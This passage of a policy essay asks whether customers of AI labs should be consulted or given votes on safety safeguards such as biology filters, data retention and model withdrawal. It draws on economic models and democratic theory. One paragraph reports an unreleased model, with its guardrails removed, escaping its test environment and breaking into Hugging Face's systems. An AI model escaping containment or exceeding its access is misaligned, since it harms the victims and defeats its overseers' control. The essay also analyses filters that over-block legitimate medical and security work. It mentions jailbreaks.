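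But suppose one wrong block in 1,000 delays urgent treatment. Then the filter delays care for about ten patients per million requests, and $2 is far too low. The lab can't work this out from its own data, because a blocked question from a doctor with a dying patient looks just like one from a doctor preparing a lecture. The hospital could find out by asking the doctors. Here customers' knowledge clearly bears on a safety decision, and it could justify a different setting for hospitals even if the general one stayed the same.

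### How much reaches the lab already

Labs learn much of this without giving anyone a formal right to be heard. Amazon told Anthropic about the June jailbreak. Open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its flaw reports, and they knew how much work they could handle, which Anthropic couldn't have learned by testing its model. By late May, they and other maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average.

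The banks and other large companies that helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had similarly specific knowledge. Anthropic learned from them that trusting another company with their data meant notifying all their own customers and changing contracts. Some also work under rules about who may read privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, so any human reviewer had to be one of their own trained staff. An outside expert on AI safety could easily miss these details.

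Still, Anthropic announced the new system 12 weeks after the 30-day rule took effect. The banks' contracts and legal duties presumably hadn't changed in the meantime, so Anthropic could have learned about most of these problems before the launch if it had been required to ask. It might have gone ahead anyway, because it thought it needed the logs and wanted to release the model, but it would have done so knowing the problems the rule would cause customers.

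Small customers have a harder time being heard. OpenAI says that customers of different sizes are shaping Private Safety Processing, but it doesn't explain how it chose them or what the smaller ones changed. If the hospital firm quietly moves to another lab, OpenAI probably won't learn that clinical questions were the reason. A right to be heard would help small customers most, since big companies can already get a meeting.

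#### Reasons to stay silent

A formal right to be heard helps much less when customers would rather keep quiet. A firm that reports a stolen key has to admit it was careless, and it may worry that the lab will suspend its account. It may also have promised its clients confidentiality. Customers have even more reason to keep quiet about near misses, because nobody else is likely to find out about them. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered actual harms but not near misses. A lab could encourage more reports by promising not to penalise customers who come forward promptly, and by accepting summaries with the clients' details removed.

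Any such channel will also attract people who want to abuse it. Anthropic describes an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them. The attacker also appeared to collect other people's flaw reports to help plan attacks. So a lab needs to verify the reports it receives and protect them as carefully as its own test results.

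### From listening to voting

The best reason to give customers more than a reporting channel is that a written form loses the context that makes their knowledge valuable. If the hospital firm ticks a box marked "wrongly blocked", the lab learns very little. Someone needs to ask what the doctor was trying to do, how urgent it was and whether the weaker model's answer was good enough. The exceptions for clinical tasks in Anthropic's August biology filter depended on such distinctions. This supports consulting customers before a decision is final, with enough time for both sides to ask questions.

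It also supports requiring the lab to reply. Suppose the lab rejects a proposed exception because it believes that doctors rarely ask about a certain toxin. If it has to give that reason in writing, a poisons specialist can point out the mistake. Otherwise, it may go uncorrected for years. A comply-or-explain duty is therefore useful even when the lab is acting in good faith, because people with local knowledge can correct its reasoning.

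A vote makes worse use of the same knowledge, since it reduces everything the hospital firm knows about its doctors to a yes or a no. If the 100 customers in the example voted on loosening the filter, and each relied on its own experience, they might well be unanimous. Having many voters can cancel out individual mistakes only if those mistakes are at least partly independent. These voters all have the same blind spot, so adding another thousand of them wouldn't make the result more reliable.

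The lab could first tell the voters about the 95 blocked requests and how dangerous they were. That would help, and a small panel could hear more than the public can. But the panel would be relying on the lab's evidence for the part of the problem it couldn't see, and it could share what it knows just as well through questions and written advice. A vote would add something if the lab understood the advice and ignored it for bad reasons, such as pressure to launch. That is a worry about the lab's incentives, and customers' knowledge of misuse doesn't show that their own incentives would be better.

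Hayek's preferred solution, leaving the decision to the person on the spot, makes sense in some settings. A hospital knows its doctors, checks their work and is responsible for its patients, so it could reasonably decide for itself how cautious the model should be when the main risk is that a doctor gets a bad answer about a routine drug dose. It shouldn't have the same freedom over questions about making a toxin more lethal. If the model wrongly helped with such a request, most of the people harmed would be outside the hospital, which has no special knowledge of the risk to them.

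## Whether customers want fewer restrictions

Even a hospital that could see every harmful request its filter missed might choose a looser filter, because wrongly blocked requests hurt the hospital, while missed ones mostly hurt strangers. This is the main objection to giving customers power over safeguards. Better information can correct a customer's mistake about how well a filter works, but it doesn't change who is harmed by the filter's errors.

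### What a customer would choose

The objection can be written as a sum. Whoever chooses a filter's setting faces a cost of

c × (wrong blocks) + λ × H × (misses)

Here c is the loss from one wrong block, H is the total harm to everybody from one miss, and λ (lambda) is the share of that harm that falls on the chooser. The chooser bears none of the harm when λ is 0 and all of it when λ is 1, in which case its losses equal society's.

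Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrongly blocking a request costs $10 and letting a harmful one through does $1 million of harm. Suppose also, for simplicity, that customers as a group choose one setting for all their traffic.

| Who chooses | Cost of the loose setting (1,000 wrong blocks, 5 misses) | Cost of the strict setting (10,000 wrong blocks, 1 miss) |
|---|---|---|
| Society (λ = 1) | $5.01 million | $1.1 million |
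| Customers (λ = 0.01) | $60,000 | $110,000 |

If customers bear 1% of the harm, the loose setting saves them $50,000 but leaves society as a whole $3.91 million worse off than the strict setting would. Customers can prefer the loose setting without any ill will. An executive on a customer panel might care about strangers and still find it hard to explain to colleagues why the company should pay to protect them.

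Customers would choose the strict setting, as society would, if they bore a little over 2% of the harm from misses. Moving from loose to strict adds 9,000 wrong blocks, which cost customers $90,000, and prevents four misses, which would have done $4 million of harm. Customers therefore gain from the move if λ, their share of that harm, is more than 0.0225.

The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If a miss did $100 million of harm, the threshold would fall to 0.000225, and customers with a λ of 0.01 would choose the strict setting. But λ probably falls as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If one miss would bankrupt a firm, the firm has no financial reason to prevent the next four, so customers might not choose the strict setting even for the worst dangers.

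A customer's request for a looser filter can also be in society's interest. If the average wrong block cost more than about $444, the loose setting would be better for both.

Some customers bear much more of the harm than others, because they are legally liable for it, because their name is on the product, or because attackers want to rob them. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave all of them another reason to worry about misses, since a reported jailbreak had led to every user losing access to the model. If each miss carried a 5% chance of a shutdown that cost customers $500,000, their expected cost per miss would rise by $25,000. This is the same as adding 0.025 to λ, which is enough by itself to make the strict setting better for them.

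### The lab's own share

Like its customers, a lab doesn't bear all the harm from a missed risk, so neither is impartial.

Labs would also like less liability for harm. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people could sue AI developers over catastrophic harm. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tomolia, 2026), the bill would protect only companies that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless could therefore be protected. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests that it expects to pay for some harm under existing law.

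But the lab also avoids most of the cost of wrong blocks. Suppose it bears 10% of that cost and 0.5% of the harm from misses, half the customers' share. The loose setting then costs it $26,000 and the strict one $15,000. The lab chooses the strict setting, as society would want, even though it bears less of the harm from misses than its customers do, because wrong blocks cost it less than they cost customers.

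That could change if customers had more power over the lab. If the lab bore more than about 22% of the cost of wrong blocks, for example because large buyers threatened to leave, the loose setting would become cheaper for the lab too. A formal voice for customers would probably increase the lab's share. This would be an improvement where a filter is too strict.

Commercial pressure already leads labs to loosen some restrictions. On 2 September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that some users of Anthropic's latest release could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, on top of the 85% cut in biology. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, described the changes as steps towards addressing customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards" (quoted in Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention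 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026). So customers had complained about safeguards in general, and Anthropic wanted them to know it had listened.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic traded safety for sales, because a more accurate classifier also intervenes less often, and Anthropic says this was part of the reason in biology. A planned share sale also doesn't force a lab to loosen every restriction. OpenAI was preparing one too, at an earlier stage, yet it limited the release of Astra, a decision Axios contrasts with Anthropic's friendly tone. But Anthropic's customers got looser safeguards without a vote, so it is less obvious that giving them one would decide whether safeguards are loosened.

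### Security teams and the "safety penalty"

Security teams make the most forceful case for loosening restrictions. David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the networking company Cisco, named their complaint on 25 August 2026. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) defines the term in its title as the friction that arises when guardrails meant to protect the general public interfere with legitimate security work. A model may refuse to unscramble malware or explain how a working exploit operates because its filter classes the request as harmful, leaving the analyst to do the job by hand. Attackers can avoid this friction by using a freely downloadable model with few restrictions.

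Bianco's main example is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model, whose guardrails OpenAI had deliberately removed for a test, escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, which meant sending them large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked those requests because they couldn't distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so it also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the data to an outside provider.

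Bianco thinks the switch delayed the response, and that most organisations couldn't have switched at all, since few of them host open-weight models as a business. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that closed models were dangerous to rely on for defence because they might refuse to examine malicious code or flag the user's account during an incident.

Both companies have a commercial interest, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models and Cisco sells security products. Still, the central fact comes from the company that suffered the breach, and it is easy to believe because analysing an attack involves much of the same material as preparing one.

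The example also shows why $10 may be far too low for c. If 1 wrong block in 100 happened during a live incident and cost $50,000 in extra damage, and the rest cost $10 each, the average would be about $510. With the earlier numbers, that would make the loose setting better for society.

But nearly all of the burden in that average falls on a small group of users. A lab could loosen the restrictions for that group and leave everyone else's unchanged. Bianco's argument is compatible with this. Bianco accepts that guardrails make sense for ordinary businesses and may even help to keep AI agents in check, but objects to them in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. An attacker can also claim to be an incident responder, so the lab would have to verify defenders before an incident starts, as the trusted-access programmes try to do.

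Bianco recommends "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation gets the final say over what its AI may do, and doesn't ask for a role in the labs' decisions. Bianco says security teams should measure how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse. Bianco argues that this has become more attractive because open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. In Hirschman's terms this is exit, and it has a safety drawback that "operational sovereignty" leaves out. A team that switches to an unrestricted model loses the lab's monitoring, so the lab can no longer notice if someone steals the team's credentials.

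Other defenders have also called for fewer restrictions. In April, some security experts and open-source developers told Fortune (2026) that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos. In June, the security executives' letter asked the government to bring back Fable 5. The Pentagon, a very different customer, had pressed Anthropic to drop limits on military use.

Banks may prefer to keep some restrictions. *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (Reuters, 2026) reported in May that a handful of the largest US lenders had access to Mythos and were hurrying to fix the weaknesses it found. A bank in that position uses the model but is also an obvious target for anyone else who gets it, so it gains from a staged release, at least until it has finished the repairs. This is an inference, because Reuters doesn't report any bank asking Anthropic to keep the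 model restricted. The large banks were also warning smaller ones about what they found, which suggests they weren't simply trying to protect an advantage.

### Microsoft and other labs' models

Microsoft has twice limited the use of another lab's model, but it demanded stricter safeguards in only one of those cases.

In May 2025, Microsoft added Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to Azure AI Foundry, its platform for renting AI models to businesses. Microsoft had earlier added a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek in record time, but it moved much more slowly with Grok 4. Days before xAI introduced that model, the Grok chatbot had made pro-Hitler statements on X. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reports that Microsoft's security staff spent July attacking Grok 4 to look for weaknesses, and that in August the company planned a private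 preview for selected customers instead of a full launch. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) cites a report by The Verge that the testers' findings were "ugly".

Microsoft delayed Grok 4 but eventually sold it to everyone on the platform, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reports. In its launch post, Microsoft said it had spent a month working closely with xAI on responsible design and had tested the model for safety and compliance. It turned its own content filter on by default. It also warned customers not to "deploy and forget" Grok 4, and told them to add checks suited to their own field and monitor the results.

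This is good evidence that a cloud host will accept a delay and lose some sales when a model might embarrass it. If a model sold on Azure praises Hitler, the headlines will name Microsoft as well as xAI, so the host bears a large share of the harm. It is weaker evidence about dangers such as hacking or biological weapons, where most of the victims would never have heard of the host. Microsoft also tested an early GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had reviewed it. It may have been less cautious then because in 2022 it had a product of its own to launch.

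Microsoft didn't need a formal voice at xAI to delay its own launch and add its own filter. Harikrishnan mentions speculation that the delay might give Microsoft leverage to demand stricter safeguards from xAI, but Microsoft's launch post doesn't name any change that xAI made to the model.

#### The limits on Fable 5

The second case is from June 2026. A day after Fable 5 launched, Babu reported for Reuters, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model. The Free Press Journal adds that the block applied to the model menu in the company's internal version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Staff could still choose other Claude models.

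Microsoft objected to the 30-day retention rule, under which Anthropic could also keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its classifiers flagged them as breaking the usage policy. The objection came from its lawyers' worries about customer data and confidential information, not from wanting the model to answer dangerous questions. But the rule was a safeguard, and if Microsoft had been able to vote on it in June, it would presumably have voted to relax it.

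Microsoft went on selling Fable 5 to others in the meantime. It offered the model in Foundry, where developers could add Microsoft's guardrails to Anthropic's. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, Microsoft lists Fable 5 as a preview with data retention, and each organisation's administrators have to switch the model on. Microsoft therefore left its customers to make a decision that its own lawyers were still considering. This is legal and sensible, but it is another sign that a cloud host can want different things as a user than as a seller.

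The firms that later helped Anthropic redesign the rule also had mixed preferences. According to Anthropic, they generally understood why storing data was valuable for security, though many objected to the rule. Businesses have long monitored their own staff for theft and sabotage, and these firms wanted help monitoring AI agents in the same way. This is in a bank's own interest, because it would be among the victims if an agent misbehaved inside its network. The customers were pushing for Anthropic to have less control over the monitoring, but some wanted more monitoring overall.

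### What deployers told Congress

In May 2026, the non-profit Fathom brought together four organisations that use AI, or represent businesses that do, for a briefing attended by congressional staff and federal officials. The organisations had a chance to say what they wanted from government. The speakers came from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group; Comcast NBCUniversal; Gusto, which runs payroll for small businesses; and the National Retail Federation.

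Their main complaint was that they carried the risk for systems they hadn't fully built and couldn't see into. David Reich, Mount Sinai's chief clinical officer, said that a health system takes on all the liability when it adopts somebody else's AI product. Hensey Fenton, a lawyer at Comcast NBCUniversal, said, "I want to know everything, because we don't know where liability starts". According to Fathom's *The Deployers Shaping the Future of the American Economy*, the labs have so much more bargaining power than their customers that even large companies can't settle liability in their contracts.

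The speakers wanted rules. Steve Abbott of Gusto, whose clients average seven employees, preferred clear and fair rules to a free-for-all, arguing that unscrupulous firms do well in grey areas. Reich wanted independent organisations to verify AI tools, with a federal seal of approval for medical ones, so that each hospital wouldn't have to check everything itself. Caroline Reppert of the retail federation asked policymakers to include deployers when they write the rules.

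If an AI tool gives a doctor the wrong dose, the patient can sue the hospital, so the hospital's λ in the formula may be close to 1 for that kind of harm. A deployer in that position has good reason to want a more reliable model and more information about how the lab tested it.

The speakers at the briefing wanted a say in government policy, which is different from a say in a lab's decisions. Fathom's account doesn't mention anyone asking labs to block more requests or delay a release, so the briefing is hard to count as a demand for stricter safeguards against misuse. Fathom favours independent verification and chose the speakers, so it is not surprising that they favoured it too. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including the labs.

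Customers who bear much of the harm from an accident can still push for less caution if caution costs them money every day and the accident may never happen. Airlines did this when they resisted extra simulator training for Boeing 737 MAX pilots. A hospital that wants a verified model may likewise resent waiting six months for verification.

### When a rule on one party makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a model to explain how things could go wrong if deployers were given power to match any liability they already carry and were made formally responsible for the safety of what they build.

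The model has two companies. The "generalist" is a lab that builds a general-purpose AI. The "specialist" is a deployer that adapts it for one market, as the hospital software firm does. They move in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the lab, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The lab invests in safety and brings the technology up to some level, or walks away.
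4. The specialist sees what the lab has done and adds more safety, or walks away. If either walks away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue equals the final product's safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each extra step costs more than the one before. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the lab stops at 0.25, because any more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, bringing the product to 0.50.

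Now the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeded. The lab can invest nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless. The specialist then has to do all the work, at a cost of 0.2401, to earn half of the revenue, 0.245. It complies because that leaves a tiny profit, but it has no reason to go further, so the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without any rule.

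| Rule | Lab's contribution | Safety of the product | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Lab must reach 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| Lab must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first and last rows are worked cases from the paper, and the middle two apply its formulas with the revenue split fixed at half each. In the paper's version of the 0.49 case, the companies also renegotiate the split to maximise their combined profit. The lab then contributes 0.245 and takes about 88% of the revenue, and the specialist only breaks even. The product is still at 0.49.

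A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the lab stop investing, and the product's safety drops to that minimum. Below 0.375, the lab does better by ignoring the rule. At 0.5 or above, the rule can't reduce safety, because the specialist must at least match the old level if it stays in the market.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for costs of this form, some minimum just below the unregulated level reduces safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the lab takes a larger share. The effect also appears in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists in different markets, a minimum for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered total safety.

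The investments in the last row of the table hold because each company knows that the other has to do its part. The companies could have agreed on them without a regulator, but the specialist moves last, and once the lab had invested 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5. The lab can foresee this, so it would invest less to begin with. Rules for both companies make the promise credible and leave both better off.

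In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the bad case to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who can then relax their own checks. According to the article, the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts duties on both labs and the firms that build on their AI models.

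In the third row, where the regulator sets a minimum for the lab alone, the specialist's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.238 while the lab's falls slightly. A self-interested customer should therefore want stricter requirements on its supplier, which is close to what the hospitals and retailers told Congress. It should also be suspicious of a formal voice that comes with new safety duties for customers and none for labs, because the lab may respond by doing less on safety.

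In the model, however, a safer product always earns more money. That is plausible for a discharge letter with fewer mistakes, but much less plausible for a filter that stops a stranger from making a toxin, since the hospital gets no extra revenue from the filter and loses some doctors' time. The model also leaves out third parties who are harmed without paying for the product. It therefore gives a reason to expect customers to push for reliability, but not for protection against misuse.

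### Which way each kind of customer would push

Whether customers want fewer restrictions depends on the safety measure. A hospital might want Anthropic to test its model more thoroughly for wrong doses, but also to loosen the biology filter and stop keeping the hospital's data.

The objection is hardest to answer in biology, where the people who lose most from the filter are doing valuable work with dangerous materials. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Drug companies would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a biological attack, so they would probably want a looser filter than society should accept.

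Most customers, though, rarely ask about biology. A strict filter would wrongly block almost none of a payroll company's requests, so by the formula the company should prefer that filter, or at least not object to it, even if it would bear only a tiny share of the harm. A vote among all customers might therefore go against the drug companies, while a panel of customers who cared enough to volunteer would probably side with them.

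The table separates what customers have said or done from what their incentives suggest.

| Restriction | Kind of customer | Likely push | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: the lab keeps data to detect misuse | Banks, law firms, hospitals, large technology companies | Looser | Microsoft limited staff use of Fable 5, and over 100 customers helped redesign the rule | They would accept monitoring if they held the data themselves |
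| Brand safety: limits on offensive output | Cloud hosts | Stricter | Microsoft delayed Grok 4 and added its own filter | Other hosts would do the same |
| Brand safety | Retailers and media companies | Stricter | None specific to this restriction | Their names are on the product, so they share the embarrassment |
| Reliability: testing for wrong or unpredictable answers | Hospitals, payroll firms, retailers | Stricter | Speakers at Fathom's briefing asked for clear rules, and Mount Sinai's for outside verification | Support would weaken if testing caused long delays |
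| Cyber: blocks on malware and exploit work | Security teams | Looser, mainly for themselves | Bianco's complaint and the blocked requests at Hugging Face | Many would accept identity checks in return |
| Cyber: staged release of the strongest models | Banks with early access | Stricter for others, at least for a time | They were still repairing flaws that Mythos had found | They gain if attackers get the model later |
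| Biology: blocks on toxins, viruses and molecular design | Drug developers and research hospitals | Looser | Users complained that the launch filter was too broad | They would choose a looser filter than society should want |
| Biology | Customers with no biology work | Indifferent or stricter | None | They have few wrong blocks and would still lose the model in a shutdown |

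## Who has a right to be heard

Drug companies would probably ask for a looser biology filter than society should accept. That is a good reason not to let them set the filter, but they might still deserve a hearing. Homeowners vote on property taxes, and nobody checks first whether they will vote in the public interest. The fairness argument for customers rests on a similar idea:

1. People who bear the consequences of a decision should have a say in it.
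2. Customers bear legal, financial and operational consequences of labs' safety decisions.
3. So customers should have a say in those decisions.

The second claim is easy to support. If a lab withdraws a model, the hospital firm has to pay engineers to rebuild its product, it may breach its contracts with hospitals, and doctors lose a tool they use every day. Most of the disagreement is about the first claim and how much influence "a say" involves.

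### The all-affected principle

Political philosophers call the first claim the all-affected principle, and they mostly use it to work out who should vote in a state's elections. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), started from the problem that a democracy can't choose its first electorate by voting, because somebody would have to decide who votes. In practice, states define the electorate by territory or nationality. Goodin argued that these matter only because people who live together tend to affect one another's interests, so it makes more sense to look at the interests directly.

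The principle becomes circular if it gives a vote only to those the decision actually affects, because the decision depends on who votes. Suppose a lab is going to tighten either its biology filter or its cybersecurity filter, and only the customers affected may vote. Tightening the biology filter would affect the hospital firm, while tightening the cybersecurity filter would affect a security company instead, so nobody can tell who was entitled to vote until the vote is over. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Where that is impractical, Goodin considered second-best arrangements, such as making the deciding body compensate the outsiders it harms. Under that arrangement, labs would be liable for harm to outsiders instead of giving them seats on the deciding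 body.

Other philosophers try to avoid such a sweeping result. David Owen's *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the version that covers only people actually affected. Hultin Rosenberg's *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (2020) would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Hultin Rosenberg's version seems to fit a lab best, because a lab can't predict every effect of a new model but knows that a stricter biology filter will inconvenience hospitals and that a looser one will put strangers at some risk.

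Under the rival all-subjected principle, the people bound by a rule should have a say in making it. This principle better supports customers' claim to a voice, because a lab's usage policy binds them and nobody else.

| Who should have a say | The hospital firm | People a misused model might harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the decision actually affects | Yes, if the filter blocks its doctors | Only those who turn out to be victims |
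| Everyone it might affect | Yes | Yes, which could mean almost anyone |
| Everyone it foreseeably affects | Yes | Yes, at least for known dangers |
| Everyone bound by the rules | Yes, on the usage policy | No |

The hospital firm has some claim in every row, but so do strangers in the first three. Goodin's chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) offers a way to compare such claims, by how frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain the interactions between people are. The firm uses the lab's model every day and is certain to be affected when it changes. A stranger will probably never be affected, but if someone uses the model to build a weapon, the effect could be extremely deep. Goodin makes the same point about oncologists, whom most people rarely meet but who may matter more to them than the neighbours they see daily.

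Goodin also notes that people can make decisions jointly without voting, and that outsiders might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. A customer could therefore have a say on filters and withdrawal dates but not on how the lab trains its models.

#### Whether the principle applies to a company

Robert Nozick thought that being affected by a decision often gives people no right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes an orchestra whose income depends on having Arturo Toscanini as its conductor. If Toscanini retired, most of the musicians would have to take worse jobs, but Nozick thought it would be absurd to let them vote on whether he could. A lab could make a similar argument against giving customers a vote on whether it retires a model.

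Owen rejects Nozick's dismissal of the principle. The comparison between a conductor and a lab is also weak in one respect, because a conductor's retirement endangers nobody outside the orchestra, while a lab's decisions can put millions of strangers at risk. The lab therefore has a weaker claim to decide alone. But Nozick does seem right that depending on someone doesn't give you a right to make them carry on. Musicians can still reasonably expect a few months' warning, and so can a lab's customers.

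### Final authority over one's own workflow

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar premise. The paper covers AI agents that act inside a company, for instance by sending a file to an outside law firm, changing the settings of a live system or giving a contractor emergency access. The lab knows its model best, but the company knows whether the law firm is an approved recipient and who is allowed to grant emergency access. The company also has to answer to regulators and clients when something goes wrong. Wang therefore gives the company final authority over such actions, because giving it to the lab would create "authority without consequence".

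Wang cites a June 2026 IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

Wang still leaves labs to decide whether to release a model or give it access to dangerous tools, because they can spot dangerous capabilities before anyone else. Where an action raises both kinds of concern, Wang proposes "layered dual control", in which the lab and the deployer each decide at their own level.

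The biology filter belongs in this mixed category. When it blocks a doctor's question, it enforces a condition of the model's release but also stops something the hospital wants to do. If the lab and the hospital both have to agree, the hospital can add restrictions but can't remove the lab's, which is roughly how things work now. So even a paper that argues for deployers' authority gives them no part in release decisions and little extra control over the lab's filters.

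Wang supports the argument by comparing official guidance in the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that all of it divides responsibility between developers and the organisations that use AI. But giving an organisation responsibility doesn't give it authority over the developer. For example, a law that requires a hospital to appoint someone to supervise an AI system doesn't let that person overrule the lab.

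Wang also has an interest in the answer. Wang, who is at Ond Holdings in Toronto, uses the paper to promote Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a governance system that attaches the approval and the evidence to each action an AI agent takes. Wang admits that being close to the system may bias the analysis towards it. This matters most for the claim that companies need such a system, and less for the division between release and everyday use, which doesn't depend on it.

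### Duties and rights

Another version of the fairness argument is that if regulators make customers who deploy AI responsible for safety, those customers should get corresponding rights.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what duties to place on companies that modify someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). The paper doesn't cover companies that use a model unchanged, but it would cover the hospital firm if the firm trained the model on old discharge letters. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, so the firm could make the model more dangerous without meaning to.

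Williams and colleagues would begin with rules for labs and voluntary guidance. They expect that rules may eventually be needed for a small group of downstream developers too. Those developers would have to register and show either that their changes to a model hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the extra risk. They could do this by staying within the limits of the lab's safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to use.

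But a firm can't stay within limits it hasn't seen, and it may end up outside them if the lab changes the underlying model without warning. Williams and colleagues accept that downstream developers often know little about how the original model was built and may not have enough access to fix the problems they find. They recommend that labs explain which changes are likely to increase risk, warn developers whose changes seem to have increased it, label versions clearly and suggest tests.

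It is unfair to make people answer for something they could not have known about or prevented. That is a strong argument for giving customers information and advance notice, but a weaker one for giving them a vote, because regulators could also solve the problem by moving the liability. Williams and colleagues point out that a contract can include an indemnity, under which one side pays for the other's losses. If the lab paid for any harm caused by its changes, the hospital firm would have less need to influence them. However, Fathom reported that even large deployers struggle to win such terms.

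The number of customers is also a reason to favour the lower forms of voice, such as notice. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. A lab can send the same notice to 18,000 customers almost as easily as to one, but it can't have a serious conversation with each of them.

### People with more at stake

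Customers can appeal to the all-affected principle, but so can third parties, often with a stronger case. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a rule that would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. In the earlier invented example, choosing the loose filter over the strict one saved customers $50,000 and cost everyone else $3.96 million. If votes were proportional to the money at stake, customers would have about 1% of them.

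Customers can reply that this is a reason to add third parties, and that leaving everybody out is no fairer. Goodin's *Global democracy* (2010) gives this reply some historical support. Democracy within states began with limits on arbitrary rule and with rulers who were accountable to a small group, which later grew. A lab that starts by answering to its customers might later answer to more people.

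Goodin's later chapter opens with a radical newspaper's prediction, made shortly before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, that the people about to gain the vote would help others to get it. Many of them instead began defending the institutions they had attacked. Customers with votes would have a similar reason to keep out anyone likely to favour stricter filters. If a lab gives customers voting power, it should give third parties' representatives seats at the same time, because customers might block them later.

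This worry is much smaller for consultation than for voting. Every extra vote for customers makes other people's votes count for less, but a lab can listen to the hospital firm without listening less to anyone else.

### Customers who can leave

Customers also chose to deal with the lab and accepted its terms. They can try to renegotiate or take their business elsewhere. The residents of a town whose water supply is attacked have no such options. One could therefore argue that customers already have a say through the market, and that formal rights should go to people who lack those options.

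This is convincing for a company that uses a model to tidy up its emails, but less so for the hospital firm, given the cost of switching. Even the Pentagon, which had several other suppliers, required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months after the department decided to stop using it, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Still, the cost of switching labs is mainly a reason to give customers time. If the hospital firm needs three months to switch, 90 days' notice removes most of the unfairness, though the firm would still have to pay for the work. A vote on the lab's decision would be a strange remedy for a problem that a longer deadline can fix. The argument for more than notice is strongest where every lab blocks the same questions, because customers then have no other lab to switch to.

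### Rivals and investors

Some customers compete with the lab or own part of it, and they could use a seat to serve those interests. OpenAI nearly had two such customers at its board meetings. Microsoft became a non-voting observer after the leadership crisis of November 2023. By the following summer, Apple, which planned to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, was reportedly about to become one too. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its seat, and Apple didn't take one.

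Microsoft said it now had confidence in OpenAI's new board and no longer needed to observe it. Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing*, points to competition law as well. European officials had dropped an inquiry after accepting that Microsoft hadn't taken control of OpenAI, but they had begun a wider review of AI partnerships. British and American regulators were also watching, so it was a bad time for Microsoft and OpenAI to look too close.

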